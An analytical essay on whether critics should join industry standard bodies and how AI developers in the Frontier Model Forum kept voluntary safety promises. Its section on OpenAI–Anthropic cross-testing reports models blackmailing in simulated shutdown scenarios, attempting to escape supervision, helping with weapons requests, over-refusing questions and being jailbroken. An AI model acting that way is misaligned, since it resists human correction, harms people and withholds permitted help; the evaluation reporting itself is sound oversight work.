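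EFF's second resignation, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), came after it lost a vote. W3C writes standards that let any browser display any web page, and its members include large technology and media companies. In 2013 it took on a standard called Encrypted Media Extensions, which helps browsers play films with digital locks against copying. In the US and many other countries, breaking such a lock can be illegal even for someone who is only looking for a security flaw.

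EFF offered to drop its opposition if W3C members promised not to use those laws against anyone unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. The promise would have protected honest security researchers while still letting companies sue pirates. According to EFF, the W3C's leaders rejected the offer and proposed a discussion group with no binding powers, which would report long after the standard was finished. The director overruled every member's objection, which led to the first appeal against a director in the consortium's history. W3C reports that 108 members then supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. It defended the standard as a safe way for hundreds of millions of people to watch protected video. EFF left in September 2017, on the day the standard came out.

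As a W3C member, EFF could campaign against the standard, but it could not tell the public how other members voted because W3C votes are confidential by default. In a statement that appears in Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017), EFF said the leadership had previously censured it for revealing even the rough proportions of a vote. A company could therefore vote against the researchers' interests without having to defend its vote in public.

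AI researchers want a promise much like the one EFF failed to get. In 2024 more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies not to sue or suspend anyone who tests their models in good faith.

EFF's experiences point to two weaknesses in a critic's seat. EFF couldn't find out what the companies at GNI were doing, and although it knew what companies wanted at the W3C, it didn't have the votes to stop them.

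### What a review of 40 bodies found

GNI, the FSC and the SFI are multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and outsiders jointly set standards for companies' conduct. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 such initiatives, with more than 10,000 participating companies. Most dealt with farming, forestry, mining, energy or consumer goods. MSI Integrity, a research group that grew out of a Harvard human rights clinic, concluded that the initiatives were useful places to learn and build trust but had failed to hold companies accountable for abuses.

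Among the bodies that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98% gave critics seats by including civil-society groups. Only 13% included the people most affected, such as farm workers, who never held a majority. Giving a campaign group a seat is clearly not enough to make a body effective. The review can't show whether critics' seats helped, because there were almost no bodies without them for comparison.

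Companies may be able to outlast their critics because reformers usually need a majority or a consensus to strengthen a rule, while a company that likes the existing rule only has to delay. Long negotiations also use up campaigners' money faster than companies'. *The New Regulators* (Kenan Institute for Ethics, 2018) found that one group had at least twice as many seats as any other on 40% of governing bodies, though that group could be either civil society or companies.

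Checks on members were often weak. Most of the 40 bodies didn't require surprise inspections. Of the 18 that could discipline a member, only 11 published the names of those they had suspended or expelled. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest bodies had directly measured their effect on the people they were supposed to protect, so some may have done good that nobody recorded.

Bennett Freeman, a co-founder of GNI, defended these bodies in *Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. He argued that their founders meant them to supplement governments, not replace them, and that it is hard to count abuses that didn't happen. Freeman had sat on GNI's board for a decade, so he was partly defending his own work. But he also admitted flaws, such as the lack of trade unions on the board of the Fair Labor Association, which monitors working conditions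 in clothing factories.

MSI Integrity prefers agreements that workers design and can legally enforce. The 2013 Bangladesh Accord on factory safety, for example, gave unions and clothing brands equal votes. It also let unions take brands to arbitration, so these critics didn't have to rely on the companies' goodwill. In 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a case that unions had brought this way.

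### Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and Apple joined soon afterwards. They gave outsiders half the seats on its board and recruited dozens of non-profits and universities. The Partnership published research and recommendations, but it couldn't inspect members' systems or punish anyone, so its critics could influence its guidance but not its members' products.

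Access Now, an international digital-rights group, joined the Partnership on AI hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". Its announcement, *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, warned that ethical principles could only be a first step. Access Now resigned in October 2020, after about a year.

In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It said it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically, and that members disagreed too much to produce anything useful for its own work. Access Now wanted a complete ban on technologies such as facial recognition that enable mass surveillance, and it recognised that the Partnership's publications could not match that position.

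Access Now's complaint about companies' attitudes counts against the Partnership, although it comes from one member's experience over a single year. The disagreement about bans is weaker evidence, since Access Now might have left even an effective body over it.

The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, disagreed, saying that it worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. The Partnership's annual report for 2020 praised its "successes in consensus-building". Outsiders could do little to check either claim, because the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to its position papers. It had taken a firm stand against using algorithms to help decide which defendants to hold before trial, but its founding companies weren't leading sellers of those tools.

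Some founding companies changed their conduct on facial recognition without any Partnership rule requiring it. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to US police until there was a national law governing its use. Meetings with critics may have made executives more receptive, but given the timing, public anger probably mattered more.

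The Partnership has since produced more specific guidance. It asks supporters of its 2023 framework on AI-generated media, including OpenAI, to publish case studies of how they apply it. That year it also issued guidance on releasing large AI models safely, and in 2025 it published a report on detecting failures in AI agents as they happen. The case studies give outsiders something to check, but companies write their own, much as chemical firms once assessed themselves under Responsible Care.

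### Civil society in Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or policing, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an approved standard can presume it complies with the law. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write these standards. A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models.

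JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its participants. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), researchers at the group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched online and found 143 people who claimed to be involved:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
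| Others | 29 | 20% |

The search missed anyone who didn't mention the committee online, so the true shares may differ. Attendance has also been larger than this sample. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), around 200 people registered for a plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, including representatives of consumers, unions, small businesses and several non-profits.

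Selected consumer, environmental, union and small-business groups have had an official place in European standard-setting since 2012. They can comment on drafts but don't vote. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, and a multinational can join the body of every country where it has a branch. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. ECOS, the selected environmental group, says that industry still has most of the influence.

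The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that an industry majority is normal because standards are highly technical, and that civil society is better represented here than in work on other safety laws. Both points may be true, but they don't answer the complaint about secrecy. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting, but the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attended or who they work for. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers of the committee, yet the Commission's digital department said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

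It is too early to tell whether critics in JTC 21 have changed what companies do. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, reported that the standards for high-risk systems were due in the last quarter of 2026. The delay was a key reason the EU postponed companies' duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, also warned that a company could take every step a standard required to reduce bias in its data and still not remove the harm. If so, critics could get the procedures they want into a standard without protecting people from that harm.

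### Should a critic accept a seat?

A seat lets critics see what they couldn't see from outside. GNI expected companies to be frank with human rights groups about the limits of their systems, and members of JTC 21 can read a draft while there is still time to change it. This may be why Natalia Giorgi of ETUC has stayed in European standard-setting, although she objects to giving private interests power over questions of human rights. But companies or governments decide what critics get to see, as EFF found at GNI. Early warning is also less useful to critics who can't share it.

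Freeman thinks patient negotiation is worthwhile because it produced standards for companies where there had been none. Sceptics reply that companies give way only to outside pressure, as they did over facial recognition. The FSC case suggests that critics can use both negotiation and outside pressure. Greenpeace's complaint could hurt Danzer partly because campaigners had persuaded buyers to care about the FSC label.

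Other critics refuse a seat because their endorsement would reassure users about rules they consider weak. Reporters Without Borders took part in the talks that led to GNI but declined to endorse the result in 2008, saying that another case like Shi Tao's was still possible under the new principles. Those who favour joining reply that a critic can later withdraw its endorsement by resigning publicly. That works better for well-known groups, but even Greenpeace's departure did not end the FSC's label.

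Some confidentiality is unavoidable, because no company will discuss an unfixed security flaw with people who might publish it. But a body can require members to keep only such details confidential. The secrecy about votes at the W3C and affiliations at JTC 21 goes much further, since it doesn't protect technical secrets.

Critics can sometimes remain members and speak freely. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who belonged to an EU expert group on AI, publicly called its ethics guidelines "ethics washing". He said the group had set out to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but had then weakened these prohibitions and listed the uses only as concerns. His criticism didn't restore the stricter wording, but the public learned from it what the group had dropped.

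Time is a bigger obstacle for small organisations. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says civil-society groups lack the money and time to take part in AI standards work. The 13 civil-society participants whom Corporate Europe Observatory identified had to follow five working groups and several dozen pieces of work. Staff who attend working-group meetings have less time for research, lawsuits or talking to journalists.

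Company money could pay for more staff, but a group that depends on it may hesitate to criticise the donor. A report from the University of Denver's Korbel School recommends government funding to ease worries about business influence. The EU already helps pay for consumer, union and environmental groups to work on standards. But public grants also create dependence, and a government that wants its AI companies to grow may not welcome criticism from groups it funds.

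Resignation letters probably make joining look worse than it is, because members seldom publish letters explaining why they stayed. Many critics still want seats. In July 2026 more than 45 organisations and experts asked the ITU for strong civil-society representation on its new AI commission, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026). In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, campaigners and academics also protested about delays to a forum that will advise on the AI Act.

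### Votes, the right to publish, and money

The bodies differ in what critics can decide, what they can say, and who pays.

| Body | Critics' formal power | Limits on speaking out | Main funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Stewardship Council | Two of three voting chambers, shared with unions and indigenous groups | Few on policy disputes | Fees from certified companies |
| Global Network Initiative | Board seats, alongside companies, investors and academics | Confidential company information | Largely company fees |
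| World Wide Web Consortium | One vote per member | Confidential votes | Largely membership fees |
| Partnership on AI | Half the board at its founding | Few, but papers rarely name contributors | Companies and foundations |
| JTC 21 | Comments, no vote | Confidential identities and affiliations | National membership fees; EU grants for some groups |

Votes seem to help critics most when critics have enough of them to block a change. Companies in the FSC can't weaken a rule on their own, whereas 57 members of the W3C voted against its leaders and still lost. A blocking vote protects against members weakening rules from inside, but it doesn't reveal secret breaches.

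Giving critics that much power may also drive companies away. American timber firms had their own label, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), within about a year of the FSC's founding, and AI developers could set up a rival body at least as easily. The SFI became stricter when buyers and campaigners compared it with the FSC, so critics' votes matter more if customers or governments prefer the body that grants them.

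Secret breaches are hard to find evidence of, and for these the right to publish matters more than a vote. At a minimum, critics need to be free to announce their own votes, explain their dissent and say when a company has refused them information. EFF couldn't have described the contents of the secret orders, but it did tell the public that it no longer knew enough to vouch for the companies. Evaluators embedded in AI labs would need the same freedom, with a short delay before disclosing security flaws that a company hasn't fixed.

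Critics need money to make use of a seat. A multi-year grant from a fund that no member company controls would let a small group keep its experts after publishing an unwelcome finding. But EU grants haven't given civil society groups much influence over European standards, and the groups that receive them have no vote. The Forest Stewardship Council does give critics votes, but its weakness is that it depends on fees from the companies it certifies.

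## Have AI developers inside shared bodies kept their promises better?

Researchers could compare chemical firms because US plants had to report their emissions to the government. For most of the period since 2023, AI developers have had no similar duty to report skipped tests or ignored warnings, so outsiders have judged them mainly by what they choose to publish. The evidence is a few scorecards and some public cases of a company signing, refusing or changing a promise. Most of it concerns members of the Frontier Model Forum.

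### What the Forum can do to a member

The Frontier Model Forum's four founders announced it in July 2023, five days after they and three other companies made safety promises to the White House. The Forum reported operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, a tiny sum beside what its members spend on AI. It publishes guidance on how to test models and set danger thresholds, and it manages a $12 million research fund that its founders and several philanthropists paid for. One grant produced 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams outside the Forum can use the questions too, so the grant gives members no extra reason to stay.

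Shared warnings are different because only members receive them. The 2025 agreement grew out of earlier, informal arrangements. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often members shared a warning or withheld one.

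In at least one case, members had a commercial reason to share information. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* describes how the three companies used the Forum to exchange information about distillation, or training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Stopping unauthorised copies could improve safety, since they may lack the original's safeguards, but US officials also estimated that the practice cost American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. Cooperation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that a member would share a warning that cost it sales.

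The Forum now plans to try sharing information with developers that aren't members. This could protect more models, but it would also give non-members one of the few benefits that a company now loses by leaving.

Because sharing is voluntary, a member that says nothing breaks no rule. The Frontier Model Forum's published membership terms don't mention inspections, fines or expulsion after a company has joined. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires that somebody can observe what an organisation does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences if the explanation is poor. Forum members can learn something about one another and can ask for explanations at board meetings, but the public terms don't give them any consequences to impose.

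### What 16 companies could show for their promises

The White House commitments of 2023 allow a direct comparison between Forum members and other companies that made the same promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. The eight commitments included attacking models to find their weaknesses, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a trained model.

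The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% in Wang and colleagues' summary but 23% in their results. The discrepancy seems to come from Palantir, which they list among the 11 companies with no points but give full marks in the detailed scores. Counting Palantir as zero gives 17%.

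The six Forum members were the six top scorers. Each scored at least 66%, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. A random ranking would put all six members on top only one time in 8,008, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Other differences between the two groups are much harder to rule out as explanations.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023, founded the Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | 78% |
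| Signed July 2023, joined the Forum in May 2024 | Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| Signed July 2023, outside the Forum | Inflection | 37% |
| Signed September 2023, outside the Forum | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 45% |
| Signed July 2024, outside the Forum | Apple | 13% |

Early signing and Forum membership overlap almost completely. Inflection is the only first-round signer that stayed outside the Forum, and it makes a poor comparison because Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were those whose business already fitted the commitments. No one can compare how well the Forum's four founders kept their promises before and after joining, because they set it up within a week of making those promises.

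The members also do different work from many of the other companies. The Forum requires them to develop or deploy frontier models on a large scale, whereas Adobe and Salesforce mainly sell software. A promise to guard model weights means less to a company that builds few models of its own. Size alone doesn't explain the difference in scores, since Apple, Nvidia and IBM are also very large and scored 13%, 50% and 53%.

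Only about a tenth of the gap comes from giving companies points for belonging to the Forum. Amazon and Anthropic each earned two points this way, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a body that shares information about risks. If we remove both indicators for all 16 companies, the members' average falls to 73%, the others' rises to 42%, and the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to 30.

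A larger problem is that the scores measure disclosure. A company that guarded its weights well but kept its methods secret earned no points for it. Companies could also earn points without doing anything. Anthropic earned them on all four indicators for marking AI-generated audio and images because its models produced neither. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

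Membership may still have had some effect. Wang and colleagues note that the Forum wrote its technical reports partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments. If a member published a better safety report after reading them, membership raised its score, though the company may have improved only its report and not the tests behind it.

### What the scorecards showed by 2026

Those scores describe companies at the end of 2024, and every leading developer has since released new models and revised its safety policy. A more recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of outside experts awards the grades. eWeek warns in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

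The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies, including four of the Forum's six members, and all four finished above the five non-members. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, and Meta came fourth. Three of the non-members, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. The institute did not grade the other two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft.

Fortune (2025) reported that Meta came sixth of eight in the previous edition, in December 2025, behind xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, neither of which belongs to the Forum. By the summer, Meta had risen two places and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Neither company joined or left the Forum between the two editions, so a change in membership can't explain either move. Meta had also received a failing grade in the index's first edition in December 2024, seven months after it joined the Forum.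 If membership improved Meta's conduct, the improvement took a long time to appear in its grades.

Members have also moved towards the outsiders on military use. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral were already seeking defence work. The bans were each company's own policy, so dropping them broke no common rule, but the competitors did loosen their restrictions at about the same time.

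A promise made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check. Sixteen developers agreed that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish a safety framework explaining how they would identify and handle severe risks. All six Forum members did. According to the evaluator METR, four of the other ten original signatories did too (Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI, though xAI published only a draft). The Forum may deserve some credit, because it had been publishing guidance on what such a framework should contain. But several of the companies that missed the deadline weren't building models near the frontier, and had less reason to write one.

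Publishing a framework didn't guarantee that a member would follow the rest of the agreement. In March 2025 Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, which also called for openness about safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and it had labelled the early version experimental. Everybody could see at once that the report was missing, so there was almost no detection lag. But the other signatories had no penalty to impose and no agreed way to decide whether Google had broken the rule.

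### Who signed Europe's code of practice?

Companies had more influence over the wording of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI than they usually have over a law. Thirteen independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil-society groups. Developers also met the drafters in separate workshops, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave them privileged access.

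The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, developers of these models must assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also use independent outside evaluators and hold back a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Act another way.

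Only five of the Forum's members signed. If helping with the drafting made companies more willing to accept rules, we would expect all the members to have signed. The table compares the members' decisions with the later safety grades.

| Company | In the Forum? | Chapters signed by August 2025 | Place in the summer 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | All | 1st |
| OpenAI | Yes | All | 2nd |
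| Google | Yes | All | 3rd |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | All | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | None | 4th |
| xAI | No | Safety and security | 7th |
| DeepSeek | No | None | 8th |
| Mistral | No | All | 9th |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. He had said in February 2025, five months before the final version, that Meta wouldn't sign the draft as it stood. xAI supported the safety chapter but objected that the rest would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Google signed despite similar worries, warning that the code might slow Europe's adoption of AI and expose trade secrets. Anthropic was more positive and said the code matched principles it already held.

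Meta, a Forum member, rejected the safety chapter, while a company outside the Forum accepted it. Meta had never promised to sign, so its refusal was not a defection, and it remains subject to the Act. But the refusal suggests that years of discussing safety with competitors, and months of consultation over the text, won't persuade a company to accept rules it considers too burdensome.

The drafting also shows how hard it is to distinguish compromise from weakening the rules. Earlier drafts required every developer of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the final list of four required risks leaves it out. Civil-society groups objected to the change, while companies argued that the code should cover only the most extreme risks. The narrower code may have attracted more signatures, but we can't know which companies would have signed the stricter one.

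Mistral signed every chapter of the code but came last in the 2026 index, five places below Meta, which signed none, so a signature should not be treated as good conduct. The index covers much more than the code, so Mistral may have complied with everything it signed. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could not begin fining developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and no enforcement record yet shows which signatories kept their word.

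### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. They arranged this directly, outside the Forum. Each gave the other access through its ordinary developer interface and relaxed some safeguards so that the tests would reach the models' underlying behaviour. Each used its own tests, and both published their findings on 27 August.

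OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found them good at following the developer's rules when a user's request conflicted with them, but worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke invented answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but made up more answers.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for flattery, willingness to help with harmful projects, and attempts to escape supervision. It judged that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most respects. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated in simulated conversations with requests for help with drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in artificial scenarios where they faced shutdown.

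Both companies published results that embarrassed them. OpenAI reported that its own models invented more answers than Anthropic's, and Anthropic reported that a competitor's model had done better than its own. A rival's staff also know from their own work where such models tend to go wrong, which most critics do not. The tests covered the behaviour of models already on sale, so neither company learned much about how far ahead the other was. This avoided the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where rivals cut safety once they know each other's capabilities.

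But the exercise hardly tested either company's restraint. The models were already public, so a bad result could not delay a release. By the time they published the results, both companies had released newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Neither had promised to change anything in response to the findings.

In early August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, claiming that OpenAI staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, and OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint exercise. Testing evidently survived the commercial dispute, but each company could have withdrawn permission at any time.

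There doesn't appear to have been a second joint round. In 2026, Elon Musk suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release, which had not become normal practice. Testing before release would be a much harder commitment, because it could reveal a company's progress and slow it down.

### Did Anthropic defect when it dropped its pause pledge?

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. This was the best-known promise of its kind, and other developers wrote similar policies.

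Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it will delay development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It no longer promises to stop if a competitor is close behind. It does promise to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and set public goals for its safety work.

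Anthropic's main argument was that a careful developer would not make anyone safer by pausing while others continued. It said the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were moving so fast. Anthropic also said that governments had not produced the rules it had hoped for, that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could achieve the strongest security measures without outside help.

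The argument about competitors is valid but incomplete. In the earlier coalition example too, a lab that restrained itself alone lost more than it gained. But the promise was valuable because it applied in that situation, since a company doesn't need a pledge to pause when pausing does it little harm. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors.

Critics thought the change set a bad precedent. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the plans for more openness but saw the revision as a sign that methods for measuring and controlling risk were falling behind the technology. He also worried that without a fixed point at which the company must stop, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that alerted people to it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the 2026 index found that Anthropic,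 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

Whether this counts as defection depends on whose rule it was. Anthropic wrote the pledge itself, and the Forum never required it. The Forum's terms require only safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, which Anthropic still has. On that basis, the company publicly changed its own policy.

In the Seoul commitments, Anthropic and 15 other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The promise makes no exception for a company with a competitor close behind. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so Anthropic could technically comply by raising them, but it would then be weakening a rule it shares with the other signatories.

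Defection also means breaking a rule that others are keeping, and the other developers had already allowed themselves exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The promise Anthropic was giving up by February 2026 was stricter than the one its main competitor had made. Anthropic seems to have abandoned its own commitment and weakened a shared one, but not to have secretly cheated anyone who relied on it.

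The wording of the new promise matters more for future cooperation than the label. Anthropic's promise to match competitors' safety efforts resembles the strategy that sustained testing in the repeated game, but it requires another developer to go first. Its promise to delay applies only if it is in the lead. If every developer adopted the same policy and none believed it was clearly ahead, nobody would pause, even if all of them preferred a joint pause. In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down together, which is at least consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave in February, when it said such coordination was missing.

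The Axios report does not show that Forum members are less trustworthy than outsiders. Companies that never promised to pause had no pledge to weaken, so counting broken pledges can only make the companies that made them look worse. Anthropic still came first in the index in which it was criticised. A weaker promise also does not always mean less restraint. OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had loosened its policy the year before. But the original pledges were meant to stop a developer before anything went wrong, and OpenAI paused only after the harm.

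## How do incentives differ between closed and inclusive bodies?

Developers that had loosened their own promises to pause were asking for common rules by the end of 2026. OpenAI, for example, proposed a starting point for shared standards in its 30 November essay *People must remain in control of the future*. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and said that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

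Common rules could help with both problems, but somebody has to decide who writes them. A closed body can choose partners that already agree, while an inclusive body has to work with whoever meets its terms. This difference affects how candid members are about failures, how strict the rules are, how long they take to write, what power members have over outsiders, and whether the public trusts the result.

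### Who hears about a failure?

A member that reports an accident may get help with the repair and encourages the others to report theirs, but a member that keeps quiet protects its reputation and still learns from the others' reports. This temptation exists in any body, but the risk of reporting grows with the number of members that receive the report. Suppose each company that receives a report has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is then about 2% in a body of three, where two others receive the report, and about 70% in a body of 120.

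The Open Secure AI Alliance is a broad group built around open models and tools, which outsiders can download and inspect. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance launched on 27 July 2026 with roughly two dozen members and had more than 120 about a week later, including Intel, Visa and BlackRock. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

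In August the Alliance proposed a confidential channel for reporting security incidents, misbehaviour by AI agents, and near misses. Nvidia, Hugging Face and three other companies led the drafting. The Alliance would analyse the reports, notify anyone affected, and point out failures that recurred across its membership. If only a few analysts read the original reports, the risk of a leak would be much lower than 70%. With a large pool, analysts may also find that a fault that looks like one lab's mistake affects dozens of companies, which they couldn't learn from three companies' reports. But the scheme relies on members to volunteer reports, and a member that submitted none would presumably still receive the warnings.

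Members of a closed body may be frank with one another but still share an interest in keeping the public ignorant, as nuclear utilities did with their private ratings. Including a critic with the right to publish would make that secrecy harder to keep, but would also give members more reason to withhold information from the body itself. One solution is to let critics publish whether a company reported a fault on time, but keep the technical details confidential until the company has fixed it.

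Information about a lab's progress can be sensitive even when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wants shared safety thresholds to use it. OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. If competitors also published their progress, everyone could check who had passed a threshold. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, rivals take more risks when they can see how close they are to one another, so labs would do better to agree on the thresholds before they all publish.

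### Does full compliance mean the rules work?

Political scientists have had a similar argument about treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that countries mostly keep their agreements without much threat of punishment. In their view, countries usually break them because the wording is vague or because they lack money and expertise, so help works better than penalties.

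In their reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was generally high, but argued that this was because governments often sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They therefore cared about a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves its members from what they would have done without it.

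For example, suppose ten labs each test every new model for two weeks. A rule that requires one week would get full compliance but add no testing. A rule that requires eight weeks might persuade only six labs, while the other four kept testing for two. Compliance would fall to 60%, but the ten labs together would do 36 more weeks of testing in each round of releases.

The stricter rule also makes cheating more profitable. A lab that wanted to test for two weeks anyway gains nothing by breaking the one-week rule, but if it stops after two weeks under the eight-week rule, it can release six weeks before its competitors. Downs and colleagues concluded that deep agreements need stronger enforcement than shallow ones, and that compliance with a shallow agreement is no evidence that members would comply with a deep one without stronger enforcement.

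Their case for starting small, set out most fully in a 1998 article, is based on members' differing willingness to accept strict rules. Reluctant countries keep the rules weak if every country joins at the beginning. The most willing countries can agree on stricter rules by starting alone, and others can join once they are ready to accept those rules.

Suppose six labs would otherwise do no testing. They are willing to test for at most 10, 9, 8, 4, 3 and 2 weeks, provided the other members test for as long. If all six form a body that requires unanimity, they can agree on only two weeks each, or 12 in total. If only the three most willing labs form a body, they can agree on eight weeks each, or 24 in total, although the other three labs do no testing.

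### What happens to the labs left outside?

The main argument for a broad body is that members of a strict group may lose business to the labs it leaves out. OpenAI raises the same concern in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, calling shared standards essential if more cautious developers are to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

Suppose each lab in the same example starts with 100 customers. The strict group gives 300 customers eight weeks of protection each, for a total of 2,400 customer-weeks. The broad group gives 600 customers two weeks each, for a total of 1,200. The strict group therefore provides more total protection as long as fewer than half of its customers leave for the untested labs.

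That calculation assumes every week of testing is equally useful, which favours the strict group. Testing probably finds more faults in the first two weeks than in the last two. If eight weeks of testing found only twice as many faults as two weeks, the strict group's advantage would disappear even if no customers left.

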